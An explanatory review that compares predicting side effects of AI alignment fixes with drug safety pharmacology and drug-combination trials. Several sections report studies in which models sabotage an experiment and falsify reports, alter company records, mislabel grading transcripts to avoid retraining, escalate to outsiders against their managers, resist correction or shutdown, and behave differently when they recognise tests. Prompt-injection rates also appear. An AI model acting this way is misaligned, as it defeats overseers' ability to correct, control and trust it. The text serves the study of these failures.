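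Li and colleagues also compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated the rules alone, the second explained the values behind them, and the third broke them into more detailed subrules. Explanations and subrules both improved behaviour in new situations. With the rules alone, models sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. On Qwen2.5, explanations reduced such reasoning from 20% to 2%, and subrules to 12%.

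In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) removed most of the outside help from training. They gave Qwen 3.6-27B a model spec and a short list of subjects and possible failures, and had it write its own dilemmas, check them and grade its own answers. The dilemmas came in pairs that differed in one important fact, such as whether the AI had authorisation, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything. They trained the model only on single exchanges, but two of the main tests required it to act as an agent over many steps.

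The rate of misaligned actions in the blackmail, leaking and murder scenarios fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. Scores for carrying out harmful requests with tools fell much less, from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100. The rate of power-seeking and similar behaviour on another test fell from 56.6% to 19.7%. The training generalised unevenly, so the first result alone would overstate how broadly it worked.

A spec about safety alone reduced misalignment the most, but the model's score on harmless tasks with the same tools fell from 76.6 to 66.8. When the spec included a chapter on helpfulness, the score stayed at about 76.7. Zhang and colleagues also found that detailed rules worked about as well as explained values, while bare titles of principles were less effective. This result and the comparison of the three specs give weak support to the view that values generalise better than rules. They better support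 including detail, whether as rules or as explained values.

None of these methods deals with every unwanted incentive. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their method would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training environments that encourage it. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models. SIGMA's developers warn that models may behave better when they recognise a test.

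### Failures still present in summer 2026

By mid-2026, the newest Claude models no longer had much trouble with the original blackmail scenario, so Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures. They designed simulated workplaces, used an AI auditor to play the people in them, and refined the scenarios that produced worrying behaviour. They warn that this search makes their failure rates a poor basis for ranking models.

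In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to say it withdraws consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one run it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that everything had gone as planned. No Claude model hid its interference, but several blocked or altered the work without permission and then told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.7 in two.

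A second scenario tested whether agents would help a company founder hide a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so once and Sonnet 4.6 never did. In other runs, GPT-5.5 made the opposite error by sending information from the founder's laptop to a lawyer and warning investors, when it would have been safer to refuse further help.

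Claude models did worst in an experiment on grading. Lynch and colleagues showed them transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. The grader only had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always "no". The prompt added that developers would use transcripts labeled "no" to train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When the prompt said that developers would instead train against transcripts labeled "yes", the rate fell to 16.7%, although the transcripts and correct answers were the same.

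A patch helped a great deal here. The original question left room to argue that an ethical refusal complied with some higher instruction. Lynch and colleagues added a definition that closed this loophole, and Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7%. In most of the remaining calls it gave no valid label, usually because it openly declined to choose one, which the researchers accept as legitimate. When they instead kept the original question and added an official option to decline, some wrong labels remained, from 4.4% for Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6.

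The transcripts concerned causes that Claude models tend to care about, so the lower error rates of other companies' models may not hold for other subjects. Even so, the pattern poses a difficulty for training based on principles. In these cases the model recognised something it considered wrong and acted on its own judgement instead of openly refusing. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same in a simulated safety team. After its managers told it to drop a well-founded concern about a misleading safety claim, it tried to email outside auditors. When the system blocked the email, the model gave a frightened employee the evidence and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies.

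### When virtue conflicts with correction

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, argue that we should expect this conflict. On the Aristotelian view they adopt, a rational agent flourishes by pursuing its own projects, with self-respect and confidence in its considered judgement. Such an agent will resist interference it regards as arbitrary and want reasons before accepting correction. People admire these traits in one another, but in a very capable AI they would reduce human control.

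To test the argument, the researchers trained models on constitutions of ten articles each. The virtuous constitution favoured honesty, justice, self-respect and deliberate choice over obedience. The subordinate one drew on Aristotle's account of natural slavery and required the model to take its goals from human authority. The starting model was Mistral-7B, a small open model that had already received general safety training. The researchers asked whether it would endorse 779 statements about matters such as power, monitoring and deference. Before the constitutional training, it gave the risky answer 32.3% of the time. Training on the virtuous constitution raised this to 52.9%, while training on the subordinate one lowered it to 14.6%.

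The size of the rise depends on how strictly one judges the answers. With another grading prompt, virtue training raised the rate only from 45.8% to 54.8%. Some of the "risky" answers also seem fairly innocent, such as a wish to be more creative.

Del Pinal and colleagues therefore tested behaviour as well, using the larger Qwen3.5-35B. In one set of scenarios the model learned that its organisation planned to replace it, change its goals or limit its independence. In another, an employer ordered something harmful, such as releasing a drug despite an unresolved safety warning. They also trained a model with little more than an instruction to be virtuous, and a control model on helpfulness alone:

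| Training | Risky answers | Acted against a decision about itself | Carried out a harmful order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 49.8% | 54.3% | 17.5% |
| Virtuous constitution | 49.7% | 51.2% | 8.5% |
| Brief instruction to be virtuous | 47.4% | 43.7% | 8.7% |
| Subordinate constitution | 29.1% | 29.3% | 63.0% |

The virtuous Qwen model acted against decisions about itself much more often than the subordinate model, but slightly less often than the control, and less often still after the brief instruction. Most of the gap between the virtuous and subordinate models comes from the subordinate constitution, which made the model more compliant. "Acting against" a decision covers anything from asking managers to reconsider, which a correctable AI could reasonably do, to blackmail.

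One test does support the stronger claim. Del Pinal and colleagues scored each model from 1 to 10 on how strongly it resisted when a simulated user pressed it over several turns to give up some power or independence. The virtuous model averaged 5.95, the control 4.83 and the subordinate model 3.85. But the virtuous constitution explicitly endorsed self-respect and independent choice, and the researchers did not reward the model during training for being humble about its own judgement or accepting oversight. The result therefore applies more clearly to this conception of virtue than to good character in general.

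Unlike this constitution, Anthropic's broad training covered deference to human decisions. The instruction that produced Kutasov and colleagues' best test-like examples told the model to object openly to rules it found unjust but to leave the final decision to humans. A developer who wants a broadly trained model to accept correction has to write that into the principles and test it separately. Obedience to whoever gives the orders is a poor substitute, since the subordinate model carried out 63% of the harmful orders.

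## Predicting what else a fix will change

Del Pinal and colleagues' subordinate model acted less often against decisions about itself, but it also became much more likely to carry out harmful orders. The researchers found this side effect because they thought to test for it. Developers planning a fix need a way to work out what else to test.

Drug developers have standard methods for predicting the side effects of each new compound. Molecules and training methods have little in common, but drug development shows how much good tests can predict and how much they miss.

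### Protein panels and safety margins

A drug can do harm by acting on proteins other than its target, known as off-targets. In secondary pharmacology, laboratories look for off-targets by testing the drug at a range of concentrations on a panel of proteins. *Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical panel covers about 70 to 200 off-targets. One well-established off-target is hERG, an ion channel in the heart. Drugs that block it can disturb the heart's rhythm.

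A drug may affect an off-target only at concentrations that no patient ever reaches. Developers therefore calculate

safety margin = AC50 ÷ free Cmax

AC50 is the concentration at which the drug has half its maximum effect on the protein. Free Cmax is the peak concentration in patients' blood plasma at the highest approved dose, counting only drug not bound to plasma proteins. A margin near 1 means that patients reach a concentration high enough to affect the protein substantially. A margin in the hundreds means the effect will probably never matter.

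Suppose a drug has half its maximum effect on an off-target at 1,000 nanomolar (nM). The cancer drug sunitinib has a free Cmax of 6.3 nM, so its margin would be 1,000 ÷ 6.3, or about 159. The antibiotic cefepime has a free Cmax of 260,000 nM, so the same laboratory result would give a margin of about 0.004, which would be a good reason to worry.

These concentrations come from *A preclinical secondary pharmacology resource illuminates target-adverse drug reaction associations* (Sutherland, Yonchev and colleagues, 2023), which reports tests of 1,958 drugs using 200 assays, though no drug went through all of them. Sunitinib affected about half the proteins it was tested on at concentrations below 10,000 nM, but only its intended target had a margin below 10. Cefepime affected none below 10,000 nM, yet six of its off-targets may matter in patients.

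Across all the drugs with enough data, the median margin was 2.4 for intended targets, 80 for previously reported off-targets, and 353 for unpublished ones. Most off-target activity is therefore unlikely to cause harm at normal doses. Sutherland and colleagues treated margins of 10 or less as potentially important, and 517 previously reported and 684 unpublished off-target activities fell in that range. The cut-off is rough, because 28% of the margins for intended targets were above 10, even though the drugs are supposed to work through those proteins.

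### From a protein to a harm

Developers who know that a drug will act on a protein other than its intended target still have to predict how this will affect the patient. Sutherland and colleagues took links between proteins and harms from three literature reviews and checked whether drugs that acted more strongly on the protein were more likely to have the harm recorded. Of the 719 links they could test, 64% were not statistically significant.

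Many of those links may still be real. Few drugs acted strongly on some of the proteins, so the test had little chance of detecting a link. A statistical model based on such features of the data classified 414 of the 459 non-significant links as unlikely to reach significance. The other 45 are more likely to be weak or wrong.

Safety margins also did worse than expected. More links were significant when the researchers used the AC50 alone than when they divided it by the concentration in patients, and the smaller number of drugs with known margins doesn't seem to explain this. Margins make sense for interpreting a laboratory result, but these results provide little evidence that they improve forecasts of which harms a drug will cause.

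The researchers then searched for new links by testing 562,744 combinations. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about 28,000 false positives, so they required a probability below one in a million as well as a minimum accuracy. Even a real correlation can implicate the wrong protein, because drugs often act on several similar ones. For example, the researchers had tested 12 drugs linked to overactive adrenal glands on both the glucocorticoid and progesterone receptors. Eight acted on both, so the drugs' recorded harms can't show which receptor is responsible.

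A panel can be more useful for explaining a harm that doctors have already noticed. The sleeping pill zolpidem acts on GABA receptors, which have no clear link to eyesight, yet in reports to the FDA the drug is associated with trouble focusing the eyes. Drugs that block muscarinic receptors commonly cause this problem, and Sutherland and colleagues found that zolpidem binds to one of these receptors at 210 nM.

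Computers can narrow down what to test. *Advanced Systems Biology Methods in Drug Discovery and Translational Biomedicine* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2012 study in which Lounkine and colleagues predicted drugs' off-targets, the unintended proteins they act on, from the chemical similarity between each drug and molecules known to act on each protein. About half the predictions were correct, which is a good rate for choosing laboratory tests but doesn't measure how many real off-targets the program missed.

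Companies usually choose off-targets by hand, based on the literature, past results and which tests are practical. Liu and colleagues tried to make the choice of panel more systematic by combining seven databases of human genetics with two of pharmacology. Genetic data can help because if people with a variant of some gene tend to have a heart condition, a drug that acts on the protein that gene encodes might cause heart problems too. The researchers produced a "safetyome" of 11,713 proteins linked to 22 organ systems, a core panel of 500 for general use, and more than 3,000 specialised panels for investigating particular symptoms.

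In a comparison of the full list with a separate database of genes and diseases, 78% of the disease categories matched, although the list and the database may share some sources. The match rate was above 90% for heart, psychiatric and eye disorders but below 40% for infections. The full list of 11,713 proteins is too long to rule out much, so the core panel is probably more useful before a drug reaches patients.

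### What else changes when researchers steer a model

AI researchers have begun to build similar panels for behaviour. One of the broadest covers steering, which changes a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For example, researchers might average the activations on requests the model refuses, do the same for requests it answers, and treat the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents refusal. Adding or removing this direction while the model runs changes how often it refuses, usually without further training.

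In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) applied five steering methods to three small models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tried to remove refusal and to reduce two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias. After each change, they tested the model on 18 datasets, which also covered sycophancy, reasoning, honesty, moral judgement and political views.

They measured success on the intended property as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. If a score rises from 60% to 80%, steering has closed half the gap to 100%. They measured "entanglement", the off-target effect, as

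√(average of the squared changes in all other scores).

If two other scores change by 3 and 4 percentage points, entanglement is √((9 + 16) ÷ 2), or about 3.5 points. Improvements count as much as declines, since both are unintended.

Scores for social behaviours such as sycophancy fell most, by up to 76%. Removing refusal also reduced scores for commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning barely changed, with average entanglement below 2%, so a developer who checked only whether the model could still solve problems would have missed almost all of these side effects.

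The refusal results need careful interpretation because the researchers removed refusals, which makes a model easier to misuse. They did this because adding the refusal direction tends to make a model refuse everything. The experiments on hallucination and bias are closer to real safety fixes, and they also had harmful off-target effects. In Llama, steering against one kind of hallucination left the model partly willing to answer harmful requests, more biased, and worse at moral judgements, even when the researchers limited the steering to certain prompts.

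The effects depended on the combination of method, model and property. For instance, two methods made Llama invent fewer facts, but one made it contradict the supplied text less often and the other more often. A developer therefore can't look up the general effects of "reducing hallucination". The results were somewhat consistent within a family of models, since the methods ranked similarly across three sizes of Qwen.

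Developers can reduce side effects without knowing exactly what they will be. The standard set-up discarded any steering that changed the model's responses to ordinary prompts too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt resembled the intended kind also helped with refusal and hallucination. It worked poorly for bias because prompts about bias looked too much like ordinary ones, so the steering switched on when it shouldn't have.

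### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one subject can change its behavior on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) builds on an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

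Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect and found that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also caused it. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers did not cause the effect, but reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers did. Because a reward gives a model much less information than a written example, this result suggests that the training strengthened something the model had already learned.

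To find out what, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many features, and looked for features that had become more active. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its initial training text. They suggest that training on wrong answers strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because that character makes those answers more likely, and that this also brings out the character's other behaviour.

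Later work supports this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' suspicion that models learn some bad behaviour from fiction.

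If the explanation is right, developers should consider what kind of character would write the answers in a dataset, as well as whether each answer is acceptable. They should also expect a small share of bad examples to have some effect before any test detects it. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers and found misaligned behaviour once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% was bad, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the same test, but on other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

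About 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated this kind of misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. A developer who detects the problem can therefore fix it with little extra training, at least when the harmful training was brief and narrow.

### Forecasts from training data

Monitoring features gives a warning only once training has begun. A forecast made before training would let developers change the data. One approach uses persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that represent character traits such as malice or sycophancy. Researchers find them by comparing the model's activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. They can then check whether a new dataset pushes activations in the same direction. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in a 2025 paper, which *Mass Producing Training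 Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites as one source of methods for screening training data.

Such forecasts are possible only if the model already represents the trait before the new training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors form early in a model's initial training and still steer the finished assistant. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's activations on test questions before narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

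Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, developed a forecasting method that needs no list of traits. They run the training examples through the model before training it on them, average its activations, and add a multiple of that average to its activations while it answers test questions. If the answers change, training on the dataset may cause the same change. The method took about a fifth as much computing time as training the model.

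They tested it on data that makes a model favour certain things without mentioning them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each one as its favourite:

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

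The first two forecasts are close. The third has the right direction but greatly underestimates the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added average and reported the best result, which a developer couldn't do without knowing the outcome. The method is promising for warning that something may change, but not for predicting the size of the change.

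Reading the data is even less reliable. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), a misaligned model wrote number sequences, and researchers removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

Ye and colleagues tested how well people can foresee such effects when the data looks ordinary. They built an automated search that proposes a dataset of about 150 examples and trains a small model on it. The search keeps the dataset if it looks normal but changes the model's behaviour in a way other models fail to predict. It produced 6,575 datasets that caused one of eight behaviours, including threatening the user, resisting shutdown and talking as if it were the nineteenth century. One set of everyday questions and answers made a model apologise repeatedly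 when criticised.

In a test on 64 of these datasets, 21 machine-learning researchers had to choose which behaviour each dataset caused. They were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing.

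Much of the model's advantage under the more generous scoring came from predicting "resisting shutdown", an effect that 67% of the datasets had. Ye and colleagues think that training made the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving stock refusals, so the effect need not mean that it had acquired a wish to survive. They also chose datasets partly because their effects were hard to predict, and some did not have the same effect when they repeated the training. Forecasts for ordinary data are probably better. Asking a strong model what a dataset might do takes little effort and gives a developer ideas for what to test.

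### An off-target effect in a released model

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.7. It had trained the model on business skills and on dealing with hostile agents, then found that this training had made the model less honest. Anthropic left the training out of the next model, Opus 4.8. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports large improvements in honesty, including a tenfold fall in overconfidence on one test.

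But Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable in some settings to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic tested both models operating a computer, with reasoning before acting and no extra safeguards. Single attacks succeeded 0.46% of the time against Opus 4.7 and 7.14% of the time against Opus 4.8. With 200 attempts per test case, attackers succeeded in one of 14 cases against Opus 4.7 and seven of 14 against Opus 4.8.

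Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.8*, strongly suspects that dropping the training on hostile agents caused the decline. This is plausible because a model that never practises against scams should be easier to scam. But the models may differ in other ways. Opus 4.8 also did better than Opus 4.7 against attacks in a web browser, although the attackers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7. Anthropic could test the explanation by training two otherwise identical copies of a model, one with this training and one without.

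### What each field can predict

AI developers have a major advantage over drug developers because they can train copies of a model with and without a fix and compare them. A drug developer can't see how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. AI developers can also run thousands of tests without putting a patient at risk, examine the model's internal features, and go back to the old version.

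The human body changes little from one drug to the next, so drug developers can reuse what they learn about it. Once they know that blocking hERG can disturb the heart, they can apply that knowledge to every new compound. Knowing a drug's mechanism similarly helps them anticipate class effects. AI developers have to recheck what they know whenever the model changes. Even the quality of a causal influence diagram depends on how well the designers know the particular agent.

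AI also has no good equivalent of a safety margin. Siu and colleagues divide the success of steering by its entanglement, which gives ratios from about 6 to 10 for their best method of removing refusal. These ratios help in choosing between methods. But unlike a safety margin, which compares a laboratory result with the exposure of real patients, they don't account for how often users will put the model in situations where the off-target effect matters.

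AI developers also have no agreed panel of tests. Companies choose many of their own tests, so one may report an effect that another never looks for. A longer panel would find more real effects but also produce more false alarms. If a fix changes nothing and a developer runs 18 independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Developers should therefore repeat the training and retest any apparent effect before they try to fix it. A panel that tests one fix at a time will also miss interactions between fixes.

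The analogy fails most seriously when a model can tell that someone is testing it. A protein reacts to a drug in the same way whether or not the reaction is part of a test, but a capable model may behave differently when it recognizes one. After researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals of being evaluated, it began to blackmail people in some runs. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 consistently rated records of real use inside the company as more realistic than most of Anthropic's tests. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 also speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task.

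Developers can reduce this problem by building tests from real work and checking internal features as well as behaviour. They can also suppress a model's recognition of tests and see whether its behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this to Opus 4.8, the effects were only moderate. That is somewhat reassuring, but the company will have to repeat the check for each new model.

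## What drug combinations show about additive, wasted and harmful effects

Testing fixes one at a time can't show what happens when a developer applies several. A second fix may add its full effect, add nothing, or cause harm that it wouldn't cause alone. Doctors face the same uncertainty when they prescribe drugs together, and some trials of drug combinations have followed thousands of patients for years. Drugs are only an analogy for AI fixes, but the arithmetic for predicting a combined effect applies to anything with a measurable failure rate.

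### Two ways to predict a combined effect

A drug combination is additive if its effect matches the one predicted from each drug's separate effect. It is synergistic if the effect is stronger than predicted and antagonistic if it is weaker. The label therefore depends on how researchers make the prediction.

Bliss independence assumes that each drug stops the same fraction of whatever the other leaves behind. If one drug stops a fraction A of bacterial growth and another stops a fraction B, then

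combined effect = A + B − A × B.

Suppose the first drug stops 40% of growth and the second stops 50%. The predicted combined effect is 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.7, or 70%. Subtracting 0.2, the product of 0.4 and 0.5, avoids counting the same growth twice. If the pair stops 85%, it is synergistic. If it stops 55%, it is antagonistic, although it still works better than either drug alone. At 50% the first drug is wasted, and at 30% it makes the second less effective.

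Loewe additivity answers a different question, which is how much of one drug can replace some of another. For a chosen effect, such as halving growth, it predicts that

(dose of A ÷ dose of A needed alone) + (dose of B ÷ dose of B needed alone) = 1.

If 10 mg of drug A or 20 mg of drug B halves growth on its own, and their effects are additive, then 5 mg of A with 10 mg of B should also halve it. Each drug is then at half the dose it would need alone, and the two fractions sum to 1. If 3 mg of A with 6 mg of B is enough, the fractions (3/10 and 6/20) sum to only 0.6, and the pair is synergistic.

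The two methods can disagree when drugs work the same way. Suppose one dose of a drug stops 10% of growth and a double dose stops 40%. Bliss independence predicts 19% for two doses, so the drug appears synergistic with itself. Loewe additivity avoids this mistake because it treats the second dose as more of the same drug. *Prediction of ultra-high-order antibiotic combinations based on pairwise interactions* (Katzir, Cokol and colleagues, 2019) reports a real example. Of the 115 antibiotic mixtures tested on the bacterium *E. coli*, the most synergistic by the Bliss standard needed only half the predicted dose to halve growth. But three of its four drugs probably bind the same target, and by the Loewe standard the mixture was additive.

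A developer who combines two fixes for the same cause should likewise compare the pair with a stronger version of each, such as the same training with twice the data. Otherwise the developer may credit the pair with an improvement that more of one fix would have achieved.

### Two drugs on one hormonal pathway

The hormone angiotensin II raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels and making the body retain salt and water. ACE inhibitors block an enzyme that helps make the hormone, and angiotensin receptor blockers (ARBs) stop it from acting on its main receptor. *Cardiovascular Risk Reduction with Renin-Angiotensin Aldosterone System Blockade* (Miller, 2010) explains why doctors hoped to combine the two types of drug. The body can also make angiotensin II without the enzyme, so an ARB might block what an ACE inhibitor misses.

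Early trials were encouraging. *Blood pressure reduction and RAAS inhibition in diabetic kidney disease* (Leoncini, Viazzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a 12-week trial in 199 people with diabetes and high blood pressure. The trial measured albumin, a protein that leaks into the urine when the kidneys are damaged. An ACE inhibitor reduced urinary albumin by 39%, an ARB by 24% and the two together by 50%, close to the 54% that Bliss independence predicts.

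The ONTARGET trial, reported in *Telmisartan, Ramipril, or Both in Patients at High Risk for Vascular Events* (Yusuf, Teo and colleagues, 2008), tested whether the pair also prevented serious illness. Its 25,620 patients had vascular disease or high-risk diabetes but not heart failure. They received the ACE inhibitor ramipril, the ARB telmisartan or full doses of both, and half were followed for more than four and a half years.

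| Outcome | Ramipril | Telmisartan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack, stroke or hospital stay for heart failure | 16.5% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| Stopped a drug because of symptoms of low blood pressure | 1.7% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Kidney dysfunction | 10.2% | 10.6% | 13.5% |
| High blood potassium | 3.3% | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| Death from any cause | 11.8% | 11.6% | 12.5% |

The second drug was almost entirely wasted for the main outcome. Yusuf and colleagues estimate, partly from an earlier trial, that telmisartan alone reduces the risk by about 21% compared with placebo. If it had removed the same fraction of the risk that remained with ramipril, the rate would have fallen from 16.5% to about 13%. The rate with both drugs was 16.3%, a difference that could easily be chance, as could the difference in deaths.

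The harms did add up. If nobody would have stopped treatment for low blood pressure without the drugs, Bliss independence predicts that 4.4% of patients on both would stop, close to the 4.8% who did. This is only a rough check because the trial had no placebo group. Ordinary practice might also produce more harm than the trial did, because the researchers excluded 492 people with symptoms of low blood pressure during a three-week trial run in which everyone took both drugs for most of the time.

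Yusuf and colleagues found the lack of benefit puzzling, because the pair lowered systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by 2.4 mm Hg more than ramipril alone did. They suggest that the patients' other medicines already provided most of the possible benefit, or that harm from the pair cancelled out its benefit.

The early trials judged the drug pair by albumin in the urine, which proved a poor guide to whether it protected the kidneys. Mallat (2013), in *Dual renin-angiotensin system inhibition for prevention of renal and cardiovascular events*, reports that albumin in the urine rose less in ONTARGET patients on both drugs than in those on ramipril. Yet more of the patients on both drugs died, needed dialysis or had a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Similarly, a developer who keeps adding fixes because a test score keeps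 improving could miss that the AI's behavior is getting worse.

A later trial of a similar pair, in people with diabetes and heavy protein leakage, ended early because acute kidney injury and high potassium were more common in patients taking both drugs. The harm was therefore not limited to ramipril and telmisartan.

### Four drugs at quarter doses

The QUARTET trials took almost the opposite approach, combining four drugs with different mechanisms at a quarter of the usual dose of each. The pill contained an ARB; amlodipine, which relaxes blood vessels; a diuretic, which makes the body lose salt and water; and a beta-blocker, which dampens the nerve signals that raise blood pressure. The comparison group took the ARB alone at its usual dose.

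*Pooled randomised QUARTET trials assessing effectiveness of a single pill for hypertension* (Marschner, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) combined results for 653 people in Australia and the United States. After 12 weeks, people taking the four-drug pill had systolic pressure 6.5 mm Hg lower than the others. Only 7.8% of people taking the pill needed additional treatment, compared with 27.7% of the others.

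The safety results are less clear. Nine people (2.7%) on the four-drug pill had serious adverse events, compared with three (0.9%) on the single drug. If the treatments were equally safe, a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the trials neither establish extra harm nor rule it out. *Efficacy and safety of a four-drug, quarter-dose treatment for hypertension* (Huffman, Baldridge and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail on the 62 American participants. Adverse events of any kind affected 63% of those on four drugs and 47% of those on one, but one person stopped the four-drug pill because of them, compared with three who stopped the single drug. These differences could also be due to chance.

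Small doses can work well together because the benefit of a drug often levels off as the dose rises. *Maximizing blood pressure lowering effects* (Yang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that an eighth to a quarter of the maximum dose of an ARB achieves 60–70% of the drug's full effect, while half the maximum dose achieves only about 80%. Adding a little of a different drug may therefore achieve more than adding a lot of the same one. Huffman and colleagues report that in earlier trials, a quarter dose of one drug lowered systolic pressure by an average of 4.7 mm Hg more than a placebo, with no significant increase in adverse events.

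But this doesn't fully explain the result. Yang and colleagues also report that two ingredients of the American pill, at the doses it used, had no clear effect when given alone. Those ingredients may have contributed little, or they may have helped only in combination. QUARTET had no group that took the pill with one ingredient missing, so it can't show which explanation is right or whether the four drugs were additive or synergistic. AI developers can run that missing test on their own fixes by leaving out each one in turn.

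ONTARGET and QUARTET fit the advice that fixes should have different mechanisms, but the trials also differed in dose, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered. They also measured different outcomes. QUARTET measured blood pressure for 12 weeks, and ONTARGET's drug pair also lowered blood pressure but didn't prevent more heart attacks or strokes.

### When the same kind of pair helped

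The CHARM-Added trial tested the ARB candesartan in 2,548 people with chronic heart failure who were already taking an ACE inhibitor. Miller reports that over a median of 41 months, 38% of those on candesartan died of cardiovascular causes or entered hospital for heart failure, compared with 42% on a placebo. Taking into account when these events occurred, the rate was 15% lower with candesartan.

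The combination still had drawbacks. More patients stopped candesartan than stopped the placebo because of low blood pressure or raised creatinine, so the American College of Cardiology's *Candesartan in Heart Failure—Added Trial* (2010) recommends careful monitoring. Barry, who summarised the trial for family doctors, notes that candesartan made no significant difference to deaths from all causes.

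Yusuf and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast with ONTARGET. Fewer than half the CHARM-Added patients were on a full dose of their ACE inhibitor, so the first drug may have left more for the second to do. The CHARM-Added patients also had symptoms despite treatment. The first explanation looks weak, because candesartan helped at least as much among the 1,291 patients who began the trial on a recommended dose. The second is more plausible but doesn't account for everything. Miller reports that in a trial of people with heart failure or a weakened heart after a heart attack, the death rate was 19.3% with both kinds of drug and 19.5% with an ACE inhibitor alone.

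A second fix for the same cause may therefore be worthwhile when the first has clearly left part of the problem unsolved. If the first has already done nearly all it can, the second may add only side effects, as with the second of two 10-point rewards for shutdown.

### Whether testing pairs is enough

Three drugs may be unsafe together even if every pair of them is safe. Miller describes a heart failure trial in which patients taking an ARB, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker had more deaths and illness. The researchers picked out this group only after the trial, so the result could have been chance, and Barry notes that CHARM-Added did not confirm the warning about beta-blockers.

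Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of fixes grows. Five fixes form 10 pairs and 26 combinations of two or more, while ten fixes form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations. Developers would save a great deal of work if they could test only the pairs and predict the effects of larger combinations from the results.

In *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli* (2018), Tekin, White and colleagues took eight antibiotics, at doses that slowed the growth of *E. coli* by only 1%, 5% or 10%, and tested every combination of two to five. Interactions became more common as they added drugs.

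Tekin and colleagues distinguish a net interaction from an emergent one. A net interaction is any departure from what the single drugs predict. An emergent interaction is what remains after the researchers also account for the smaller combinations. Let w₁ be the fraction of normal growth that remains with drug 1, w₁₂ the fraction with drugs 1 and 2, and so on. With three drugs, the pairs predict

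growth = w₁w₂₃ + w₂w₁₃ + w₃w₁₂ − 2w₁w₂w₃.

Suppose each drug alone leaves 90% of growth and each pair leaves 75%, less than the 81% that Bliss independence predicts. For all three drugs together, the single-drug effects predict 72.9% and the pair effects predict 56.7%. If 65% remains, the trio has net synergy because it suppresses growth more than the single-drug effects predict, and emergent antagonism because it suppresses growth less than the pair effects predict. Larger combinations in the experiment tended towards this pattern, so extrapolating from synergistic pairs would often have overestimated their effect.

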